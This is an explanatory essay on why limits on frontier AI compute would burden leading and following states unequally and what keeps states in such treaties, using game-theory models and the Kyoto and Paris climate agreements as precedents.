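# Unequal burdens and compliance with international limits on frontier AI

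## Why limits on frontier AI fall unequally, and what makes a state keep to them

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have called for limits on how far or how fast the technology advances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two such appeals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In a March 2023 letter, the institute asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and in an October 2025 statement it asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Later plans set out the terms of a deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines one of them, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United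 States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

No court could compel either government to carry out such a plan. Each would join by choice and could withdraw. They would also bear different burdens. The leader, meaning the state or firm ahead in frontier AI, stops doing something it can already do, while the follower, which is behind but able to catch up, may give up nothing for some time. The United States would be the leader in an agreement made today, because its firms have more computing power than China's.

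### How one rule costs two states different amounts

Most proposals define their limits in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, and thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which regulators care about but often learn only after training, whereas a developer must plan its compute beforehand and house the hardware in large, visible buildings.

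A compute cap forbids using more than a set amount of compute, either in one training run or in total. A compute threshold allows training above a set amount but attaches a duty to it, such as notifying the government or testing the model. Licensing requires an authority's permission to train or release a model, or to sell a chip. A threshold can develop into licensing. In Belfield's sketch, a duty to give notice before a large run becomes, over the years, a compulsory risk assessment and then a requirement for advance approval. These rules directly affect few firms because frontier runs cost so much, and Belfield expects international governance to concern the five to ten biggest companies.

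Suppose an agreement sets the same cap for every state, 10²⁷ FLOP per training run (the numbers here are invented). Firms in the leading state had planned a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, so they must give up nine-tenths of that compute and whatever revenue or discoveries the larger model would have produced. The follower's largest run this year is 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can sign without changing anything. If its runs grow tenfold in two years, the cap begins to constrain it only at the end of the second year, when its largest run matches the leader's.

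The follower can also gain on a halted leader without large training runs of its own. Ideas spread through published research, departing staff and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind draws about 81 percent of its initial progress from this diffusion. But diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. Gan derives the 81 percent from assumptions about the size of the lead and the catch-up time, so the figure is only as reliable as those assumptions.

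A different kind of limit can put the burden on the follower. If both states must stop improving their models, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts, and the follower gives up its chance to close the gap. Negotiators can also write differentiated obligations, which are treaty duties that differ between groups of parties, as they did in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

### Compliance and depth

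An agreement can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Participation is whether a state joins an agreement and stays in it, and compliance is whether a party does what the agreement requires. Depth is how far the agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done anyway, and durability is how long it keeps both its members and its effect. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, states would comply fully with a compute cap set above every planned training run, but the cap would have no effect.

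Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who belong to what their critics call the "managerial" school, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They reason that governments have no time to reconsider every month whether a treaty still benefits them, that officials follow established rules by habit, and that a treaty that took years to negotiate already reflects the interests of those who signed it. Wilful breach therefore seems rare to them. They trace most apparent breaches to unclear wording, to a state's limited capacity, or to the time that social and economic change takes.

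Chayes and Chayes's examples carry over to AI fairly well. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so American lawyers under President Nixon devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales, and it remained arguable whether this broke the rules. A compute cap would invite similar disputes, such as whether the compute a firm uses to generate training data counts towards the training run. To show how capacity matters, they contrast a ban on nuclear tests, which any government can obey by not testing, with a duty to cut sulphur dioxide, which requires it to regulate power stations and drivers. Limits on frontier AI are closer to the sulphur dioxide duty, because private companies do most of the training. If the managerial view is right, the remedies are clearer rules, help for weaker states and more openness, and the parties should aim for an "acceptable"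 overall level of compliance and tolerate some lapses.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in two districts make equally few mistakes at concerts. She concludes that her own district's cuts to rehearsal time did no harm, overlooking that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they sign treaties that require little of them.

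A model of two countries cutting tariffs from 100 percent shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of mutual compliance. Threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to suspend it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues gives their model mixed support. SALT II, the Soviet-American arms treaty of 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, so compliance with it would have proved little. But they concede that START, the later treaty on strategic weapons, cut warheads by 40 percent with no strong enforcement, and they can only suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes those cuts look deeper than they were. Their best case is oil pollution at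 sea. Limits on discharges had little success between 1954 and 1978. The rules that followed required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see the tanks, and a tanker without the right certificate risked detention at a cost of some $20,000 a day.

Counting breaches will not settle this dispute. Chayes and Chayes deny that anyone could measure the general level of compliance, and they call their own starting point an assumption. Downs and colleagues picked their cases as counterexamples and do not claim that they are typical. The argument from depth seems more relevant to frontier AI. A useful cap would stop the leading state from doing something it very much wants to do, and compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under such a cap.

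### Self-enforcing agreements

No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) treats this as the essential feature of such treaties. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member can gain by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. The others must also actually want to carry out that response. A threat to end all cooperation permanently after a single breach fails this test, because once the breach has happened, everyone, including the injured parties, would do better to forgive it and start again.

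Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works this out for any number of identical countries. If z countries restrain themselves, each of them gets dz − c and each of the others gets bz. Here c is what a country gives up by restraining itself, and each country's restraint adds d to the payoff of those that restrain themselves and b to the payoff of those that don't. Take b = d = 3, c = 4 and five countries. If all five restrain themselves, each gets 11, compared with 0 if none does. But the agreement that holds has only two members, who get 2 each while the three outsiders get 6 each. A third country would go from 6 to 5 by joining, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then lose by restraining itself alone and would stop too, leaving both with 0.

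In general, the agreement keeps the smallest whole number of members greater than c/d. With d = 1 and c = 149, it can keep 150 members, but each gains only 1 from full cooperation. Barrett concludes that near-universal cooperation is possible mainly when there is little to gain from it. In the model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, which is more encouraging for a deal between two AI powers.

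Barrett also applies the model to the debate over compliance. The managerial school considers compliance but ignores states that never join, while Downs and colleagues conflate joining with complying. International law has a norm that states keep the treaties they sign, but no norm that they must sign. When Barrett assumes that every signatory complies as a matter of principle, the agreement sustains no more members than before (except where restraint gets cheaper as more countries join). The worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do by leaving, so a threat that prevents departures also prevents breaches. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) concludes that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that tighter limits alone would not make it work better.

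These results assume identical countries and actions that everyone can see, and neither assumption holds for frontier AI. A state that would never openly leave an agreement might stay in and train in secret, which is why Gan sets separate tests for joining and complying. Monitoring must be good enough that a state expects to lose by a secret advance, and it must impose a small enough burden that both states still prefer the monitored pause to an open race. In Gan's example, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes the race. A 32 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter a secret advance. The threat to resume the race is also credible, because the injured state recovers more in strategic position than it loses in added cost and danger.

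It is harder to make the pause last. Chips keep accumulating during it, so the time a cheating follower needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years in. Deterring it takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the two states would pay. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, the mechanism means that an agreement can become unsustainable even though neither government has changed its mind.

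### A simplified condition for staying

The ideas above reduce to a rough test. It is a simplification: it treats staying as a single decision and puts every consideration on one scale. Let B be what a state gains from the others' restraint, C what its own restraint costs it, S the side payments it receives as a member and P the penalties it would suffer on leaving. Let p be the chance that its exit ends the others' restraint. A member gets B + S − C. A state that leaves still enjoys the others' restraint with probability 1 − p, and pays the penalties, so it expects (1 − p)B − P. Staying is at least as good when

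pB + S + P ≥ C.

With invented values and p = 0.5, a leader and a follower come out differently.

| | B | pB | C | S + P needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Follower | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The leader gains more from the agreement than the follower does, but it would still leave unless payments or penalties made up a shortfall of 3. The follower would stay without them. The leader would need less if it were more confident that its exit would end the follower's restraint. If it put the probability of that at p = 0.8, it would stay without payments or penalties.

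B also depends on the follower giving something up. Under the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP described above, the follower gives up nothing at first, so the leader's B is close to zero and its shortfall is close to 8.

When a member can cheat secretly, its decision also depends on the probability q that the others detect the breach. If they respond to a detected breach as they would to an exit, a member complies only when q(pB + S + P) is at least C. At q = 0.5, the follower in the table would cheat, although it would not leave.

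Treaty drafters can change these quantities. A side payment is money, technology or access given to a party to make joining or complying worthwhile. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from Inside Climate News, reports that India signed the ozone treaty in 1992, when it was losing trade with countries that had already signed and had been promised payments if it joined, so S and P worked together. A grace period gives some parties extra time before the same duty binds them, which lowers the follower's C and, while it lasts, the leader's B. Graduation moves a party into the more heavily bound group once it passes a set threshold, so the leader can expect real restraint from the follower later. Leakage is the movement of the restricted activity to those the limit does not bind, which reduces B for every member.

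The obvious side payment for AI is access to chips. Belfield proposes letting only states with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. That would attract a follower that depends on imports, but it would offer little to a leader whose own firms design the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the laggard could offer concessions to a state so far ahead that it refuses to join.

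How much such payments achieve may depend on how the parties differ. Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010, *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*) find that when countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, inequality has no important effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. When countries differ only in the damage they suffer, greater inequality increases the cooperation that payments among members can buy. If that carries over to AI, which is far from certain, payments would achieve most where one state fears the technology much more than the other, and less where the states differ mainly in what they would have to give up.

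### Loss of rank

So far the condition counts only what each state gets for itself, but rivals also care about who is ahead. Let R be the value a state places on the rank it loses by staying in the agreement instead of leaving. The condition becomes pB + S + P ≥ C + R, and small values of R are enough to reverse the results in the table. With the 3 it needs, the leader barely stays. If the cap also lets the follower close the gap, and the leader values that loss at 2, the leader leaves again. The follower met the original condition exactly, so if the agreement freezes the gap and makes second place permanent, an R of 1 is enough to make it leave.

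R can also be negative, since a leader that expects to lose its lead in an open race may welcome a freeze. With R = −3, its total cost falls to 5, and it stays in the agreement without any payment. But one state can rise in rank only if the other falls, so terms that attract one tend to deter the other.

Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal argues that it obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less among many. Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the problem, in an exchange with Powell and Snidal titled *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. But even Snidal's argument is discouraging for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since it would involve only two states.

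Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The "winner's advantage" measures how much finishing first matters, from 0, where a state loses nothing by coming second, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Losing control of the technology harms both states, possibly by more than victory is worth, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from surveys of researchers. Both states race when they are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, and both pause when they fear it enough. Between these outcomes, there is one region where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees the leader's caution as its one chance to overtake. A smaller winner's advantage lowers the level of fear at which pausing becomes rational.

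The leader is therefore not always the reluctant party. Roussel and colleagues describe a confident leader that pauses because it expects to win anyway, whereas Aarne and Petrie describe a state far ahead that sees no reason to join. The disagreement depends largely on whether the leader believes its lead would survive the pause, and on what losing it for a while would mean. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits it out. The follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The leader's R is small if only that last step matters, but it may be the largest number in the condition if a rival could use a two-year lead to military or political effect.

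## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Climate negotiators have tried two ways of dividing a burden among very unequal states. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised states and none for the rest. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for every state to set its own target. Kyoto is the closer precedent for a compute cap that constrains only the states leading in AI. Every state that stayed in Kyoto through the first commitment period met its target, but the United States never joined, Canada left before the period ended, and Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period.

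### How Kyoto divided the burden

The Kyoto Protocol takes its guiding principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", from the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the climate, but how much each must do depends on its part in causing the problem and on its means. Annex I of the convention lists the industrialised states, including Russia and other formerly communist countries. These states agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but by 1995 it was clear that few would come close.

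Governments meeting in Berlin that year decided to negotiate something stronger. As Wold, Hunter and Powers recount in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2013), the Berlin Mandate called for numerical targets for industrialised states and ruled out new commitments for developing ones. The United States accepted this exemption, which later caused so much trouble, two years before the Kyoto conference.

Countries set their Kyoto targets by bargaining, without a formula. Small island states wanted a 20 percent cut by 2005, the European Union wanted 15 percent by 2010, and the United States offered only to return to 1990 levels. The final text required an average cut of 5.2 percent from 1990 levels, measured over the five years from 2008 to 2012. The United States accepted a cut of 7 percent, Japan and Canada 6 percent each, and the EU 8 percent, which it then divided among its members. Russia only had to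 stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could increase its emissions by 8 percent.

Each of these states received an emissions allowance in tonnes and could sell whatever it did not use. It could also earn credits by paying for emission cuts elsewhere, including in developing states. To comply, it needed enough allowances and credits at the end of the period to cover all its emissions.

The United States had insisted on emissions trading largely because of Russia. Russian emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so a limit at the 1990 level would leave Russia with a huge surplus to sell, which critics called "hot air". According to a 1999 account of the talks that Wold and colleagues reprint, American officials went east to explain the windfall to their Russian counterparts. The EU objected that the United States could buy this surplus and avoid cutting anything at home. India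 and China objected more fundamentally that trading created rights to the atmosphere before anyone had debated how to share them. Near the end of the last night, the chairman, Raúl Estrada, read out a three-sentence article on trading and brought down his gavel while India was raising its flag to object.

Hot air worked as a side payment to Russia, whose ratification became essential. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by 55 states, including Annex I states that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so once it refused to ratify, the others could not reach the threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17 percent. Russia delayed until late 2004, ratifying after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

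Negotiators settled the penalties later. According to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, a state had 100 days after the final review of its emissions to buy any units it lacked. If it still fell short, a ten-member enforcement branch would declare it non-compliant. Under the draft rules in UNFCCC (2001), the state would then lose 1.3 times its excess from its allowance for the next period, have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and be barred from selling units in the meantime. A state with an allowance of 1,000 million tonnes that emitted 1,100 million would start the next period 130 million tonnes down, in effect having borrowed 100 million tonnes from its future allowance at 30 percent interest.

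That debt was easy to escape. No one had yet set the allowances for the next period, so a state could ask for a larger one to offset the deduction, or refuse a target altogether. It could also leave the Protocol on a year's notice. Under Article 18, penalties can bind states only through a formal amendment, but governments adopted the rules by an ordinary decision, according to the UNFCCC.

### The states that refused or left

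In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution named after Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It urged the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I states without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing states in the same period. One reason senators gave was that emissions from developing states would overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015.

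The Byrd-Hagel resolution was only advice, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. President Clinton's government signed Kyoto in 1998 and never submitted it for a vote. President Bush then rejected it, raising the same two objections as the resolution. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he tells four senators that Kyoto "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy.

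Canada did ratify, but its emissions in 2009 were about 17 percent above the 1990 level, and it had promised to cut them to 6 percent below. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and argued that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never faced the 1.3 deduction. In terms of the condition for staying in an agreement, Canada faced a large, near-term cost of complying, no penalty for leaving, and little risk that its exit would end other countries' restraint.

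Japan met its first-period obligations, partly by buying emissions credits abroad, but announced in 2010 that it would not accept a second-period target under any circumstances. It objected that Kyoto covered only about a quarter of world emissions and left out the two largest emitters. Russia refused on similar grounds, although it had given up very little. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, went ahead with the EU, Australia, Switzerland, Norway and a few others. Governments ratified the necessary amendment so slowly that it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

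### A perfect record of compliance

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) gives the fullest account of who met the first-period targets, using the final figures for emissions and trades. Of the 38 states with targets, 36 took part to the end, and 27 of those stayed within their limits without needing to buy units. The other nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 percent of the emissions under the cap, and they covered it with traded units, so all 36 states complied.

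The parties also beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but hot air from the former Soviet bloc accounts for 2.2 billion of that, and generous rules on counting forests and land use account for another 0.4 billion. Shishlov and colleagues point out that the group would still have met its target without either one of these. Without both, it would have slightly exceeded its limit and needed the credits from projects in developing states, which came to 0.3 billion tonnes a year.

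An earlier study, *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), shows how little the treaty required. It put the participants' total reduction at 24 percent, against a joint target of 4 percent excluding the United States and Canada. Reductions in the former communist economies before 1997, before any country had signed the treaty, were equivalent to 18.5 percent of the whole group's starting emissions. Even if the United States and Canada had taken part, the full group would already have been meeting its target when it signed.

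Morel and Shishlov then consider stricter versions of the treaty. Removing the hot air would have raised the participants' target to a cut of 22.5 percent, which they would have missed by just 32 million tonnes. If the United States and Canada had also stayed in, the shortfall would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or 6.4 percent of starting emissions. Only the second version would have forced the group to do much more than it did. The financial crisis also helped governments considerably, since emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

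Special terms eased the targets further. One clause let Iceland exclude four industrial plants, which produced about 14 percent of its emissions, from its national total. Another, on land clearance, increased Australia's allowance by nearly a third of its starting emissions. Such terms helped persuade states to join, and most had little effect on the overall total.

This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states comply well with treaties that demand little. It is weaker evidence about penalties, which were barely tested. The University of Eastern Finland's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance mechanism* reports that the committee dealt with eight cases of non-compliance, but since every remaining state met its target, the enforcement branch never had to impose the 1.3 deduction. The committee also never used its power to warn states early that they were heading for a breach.

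A compute cap could go wrong in the same way. If negotiators based each state's allowance on its highest past use, or on plans it had already abandoned, a state could receive a surplus without reducing its compute use and sell that surplus to the leading AI state. The leading state would then train as much as before, and the records would show full compliance.

### The effect on emissions

Economists have tried to estimate what emissions would have been without Kyoto. One common method is synthetic control, in which researchers weight countries without targets so that their combined emissions match those of a country with a target in the years before the treaty. They then attribute any later gap between the two to the treaty.

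Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied this method to the major emitters with binding targets, using data on countries and American states. They found very little evidence that Kyoto reduced these emitters' carbon dioxide emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalised version that can handle many treated countries together, and estimated that emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the treaty.

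The two results conflict less than they seem to. An effect of a few percent is hard to detect in any one country, where a warm winter or the closure of a steelworks can change emissions by as much, but it is easier to detect across the whole group. Both methods, however, have few good comparisons to draw on, because most rich countries had targets. If Kyoto pushed some production into countries without targets, it raised emissions in the comparison group and made the treaty look more effective than it was.

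A separate study of Europe's carbon market suggests that at least some of the reduction was real. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto.

The participating states produced about 24 percent of world emissions in 2010, so if the 7 percent figure is right, the reduction would be a little under 2 percent of the world total. That is roughly one year's growth in world emissions at the average rate between 1990 and 2010.

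Leakage to states without targets would reduce the saving further. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for leakage by calculating the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that each country buys from each other country, sector by sector, including the emissions from imported parts. They then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the costs of trading, to test whether trade changed when one partner took on a target and the other did not.

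Comparing states that committed to emissions targets with those that did not requires care, because states chose whether to commit. Aichele and Felbermayr explain in a VoxEU article that a government that expected its emissions to fall anyway had less reason to refuse a target. After allowing for this, they find that commitments raised the carbon embodied in imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent, and the emissions per unit of those imports by about 3 percent.

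Their companion study, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, reaches a harsher conclusion, that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions. A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions behind everything it consumes, including imports. To separate the effect of Kyoto from the reasons for joining, the two economists used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a government's general willingness to join treaties. They estimate that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent, did not reduce footprints, and raised the ratio of imported to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. The method assumes that whatever leads a state to join the court affects its emissions only through Kyoto, which is open to doubt because EU members joined both and shared many other policies.

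Later work points to a smaller effect. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* puts leakage at slightly above 4 percent of traded emissions and finds that the Eastern European countries strongly affect the earlier estimates. China's entry into the World Trade Organization is another complication, because it came at the end of 2001, just before most states ratified Kyoto, and would have increased carbon-heavy imports in any case. Wang (2019), in *Kyoto and Trade*, examined American imports from 1990 to 2010 and found that states with targets sold the United States less from the most emission-intensive industries after Kyoto took effect. Wang found little evidence, however, that states without targets came to specialise in those industries.

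Leakage was therefore probably real, though researchers still disagree about whether it cancelled the whole saving. Leakage under AI limits could be larger or smaller. A steelworks takes years to relocate, whereas a firm can send a training run abroad if a data centre there has the chips.

### Competing explanations of the failure

The Kyoto Protocol did not bring in the United States, required little of its members, and did not last. Much of the disagreement about why it failed comes from treating these separate failures as one.

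American politicians gave the exemption of developing states as the explanation. The exemption clearly helps explain why world emissions kept rising, since the treaty put no limit on the countries where they were growing fastest. It explains less well why the United States stayed out, since thirty-six other states accepted the same exemption and met their targets. The Senate had also not asked developing states to make the same cuts. Its resolution called for scheduled commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, which a cap on emissions growth would have met. But the Berlin Mandate had ruled out even that, and at Kyoto the parties could agree only to postpone the subject for a year.

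Domestic politics explains more of the American refusal to ratify Kyoto than the exemption for developing states does. The Senate voted before the protocol was written, and industry groups were preparing a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global, and it won't work". The Paris Agreement offers a partial test, because developing states set targets under it too. The United States has left that agreement twice, each time under a Republican president, and has rejoined once under a Democrat. If the exemption had been the main obstacle, removing it should have produced steadier membership. The test is imperfect because the targets are still unequal, and President Trump complained in 2017 that China could go on increasing its emissions for years.

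In hindsight, high costs look like a poor explanation. Michael Grubb, a climate policy researcher at University College London, puts the cost of compliance at less than 0.1 percent of GDP for the EU and even less for Japan. That is between a tenth and a quarter of what many experts had predicted. But the United States did not take part, and a recession and a surplus of Russian and Ukrainian emission units kept prices low. American buyers would have pushed those prices up.

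Governments also had to rely on conflicting forecasts in 1997. Advertisements warned that energy prices would rise by more than 20 percent, while a Department of Energy study found that the United States could return to 1990 emission levels by 2010 at little or no overall cost. A country leading in AI would be much less certain about what it was giving up by accepting a compute cap, and the firms with the most to lose would supply many of the estimates.

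Weak penalties help explain Canada's withdrawal, since it could leave without penalty just before it had to pay for exceeding its target. They do not explain why the United States stayed out, because a penalty for breaking a treaty does not apply to a state that never joins. They also mattered little to the other members, most of which had surplus allowances. Stronger penalties might well have made things worse by driving away states that joined because the obligations were light. In Barrett's terms, Kyoto had no means of enforcing participation.

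The fixed list of states with targets did the most damage later. Annex I reflected the world economy of 1992, and Kyoto had no rule for moving states onto the list as they grew richer. Adding a state required an amendment and that state's written consent. South Korea joined the OECD, the group of rich economies, in 1996 and never had a Kyoto target. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before the first commitment period began. By 2010 Japan could accurately say that a second round of targets would cover a shrinking share of global emissions.

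A graduation rule would not have satisfied the Senate, which wanted developing states to make commitments in the same period. It might have kept Japan, which had paid to comply and whose complaint was about who else would be bound. Nobody can test this, and China and India might have refused to join a treaty that would limit them later. It seems likely that American politics and the exemption together kept out the United States, which would have been Kyoto's largest member. It also seems likely that generous allowances made the treaty undemanding and that the fixed list of bound countries made it end sooner.

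### The developing states' case

Many developing states saw the exemption as the fair part of the treaty. The industrialised states had grown rich while causing most of the warming, and the 1992 convention committed them to act first. In *Look who's talking!*, the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, answers Bush's complaint about exempt "population centres" by noting that these populations contribute very little to emissions. The United States had less than 5 percent of the world's people, but Bush acknowledged in a 2001 speech, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, that it produced almost 20 percent of the world's man-made greenhouse gases.

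States also disagreed about the baseline. Kyoto measured cuts from each state's 1990 emissions, so those that had polluted most received the largest allowances. African states, China and India backed proposals to allocate emissions per person, or at least to move towards equal shares over time. A cap on AI compute that started from present use would raise the same complaint, because the states that use the most compute now would be entitled to the most under the cap.

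The second argument is that the rich states broke their own promises. In *The Gap Between Commitments and Implementation*, written for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Yu (2009) calculates that emissions from Annex I states fell by 4.7 percent between 1990 and 2006, but rose by 9.9 percent if the former communist economies are excluded. Yu also counts 21 Kyoto parties that had not yet reached their targets. This criticism was premature, because the targets applied only from 2008 and all the states that stayed in the protocol later complied. The 9.9 percent rise is more damaging, because the same states had agreed in 1992 to aim for 1990 levels by 2000.

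The complaint about money is stronger. The convention obliges the richest states to provide "new and additional" funds, but Yu finds that nearly everything they reported was part of their ordinary aid budgets. Public climate finance available or pledged totalled about 29 billion dollars, while the UNFCCC estimated that developing states would need at least 262 billion a year by 2030. The accounting was loose enough for the United States to report 277 billion dollars of support for emission cuts between 2001 and 2004, including export credits, loan guarantees and some private investment. In 2007, an expert group under the convention implied that rich states had not yet carried out their duty to share technology.

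Developing states also had trouble using the compliance system. South Africa, acting for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing states, once filed a complaint about late reports from 15 industrialised states. The committee's advisory branch could not decide whether to take it up.

Rich states made a new pledge at the Copenhagen conference in 2009 to raise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Global Evolution of the Climate Change Regime*. They missed that deadline and first passed 100 billion in 2022, by the OECD's count.

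These failures justify considerable mistrust, but not a permanent list. The case for exemption based on past emissions and low incomes is strong for India and most African states, but much weaker for Singapore or Qatar, which also had no Kyoto target despite being richer per person than several Annex I members. The record also matters for side payments in AI agreements. If a leader promises chips or access to models in return for a follower's restraint, the agreement needs to define what counts as delivery, or the two sides will count it differently.

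### Paris and self-chosen targets

The Paris Agreement dropped the two lists. Every party must submit a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with one that goes further. The parties share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but no rule divides the necessary cuts among them. Parties are legally required to submit a plan and report on their progress, but not to reach their targets, and the committee that oversees compliance can only advise them, not punish them.

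The Paris Agreement still treats developed and developing states differently, but less strictly than the Kyoto Protocol did. Developed states should take the lead with economy-wide cuts and must provide finance. Developing states can start with weaker targets and move towards economy-wide ones over time, and each effectively decides how quickly to do so.

This solved the problem of participation. Almost every state joined, and the agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had needed more than seven. Because the targets were not binding, President Obama could also accept it without a Senate vote, but the next president could leave without one too.

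The first American withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026. That month the president also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself. The Paris Agreement still has 194 parties, counting the EU, and only Iran, Libya and Yemen have never joined. No other member left after the first American withdrawal.

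The Paris Agreement let no party give notice of withdrawal during its first three years and requires a year's notice after that, so the first withdrawal took more than three years from its announcement and the second took one year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of Paris and several arms and environmental treaties, and finds that they mainly regulate how a single state may leave and set no conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. For a cap on training compute, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. A year's notice would give the remaining members more warning, but it might keep a member bound by the cap while the outsider overtook it.

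Members have been slower to do what the Paris Agreement requires than they were to join it. New plans, with targets for 2035, were due by 10 February 2025. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and only 13 of the 195 parties met it. By the end of September, 64 parties, which produce about 30 percent of world emissions, had submitted plans. China and the EU submitted theirs in November, around the time of the annual climate conference in Brazil.

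The plans also fall well short of the goal. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every state fully carried out its plan, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place. Fully carrying out the plans would put 2035 emissions about 15 percent below their 2019 level, but limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of about 35 percent, and limiting it to 1.5°C requires about 55 percent. The outlook has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when expected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, but cheaper solar power and batteries would have brought some of that improvement anyway.

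Self-chosen limits would suit AI less well than climate. Even a small cut in emissions slows warming a little, so a weak pledge still has some value. If each government set its own compute cap, the leading country could set one above its largest planned training run, and the country behind it would have little reason to set a stricter one.

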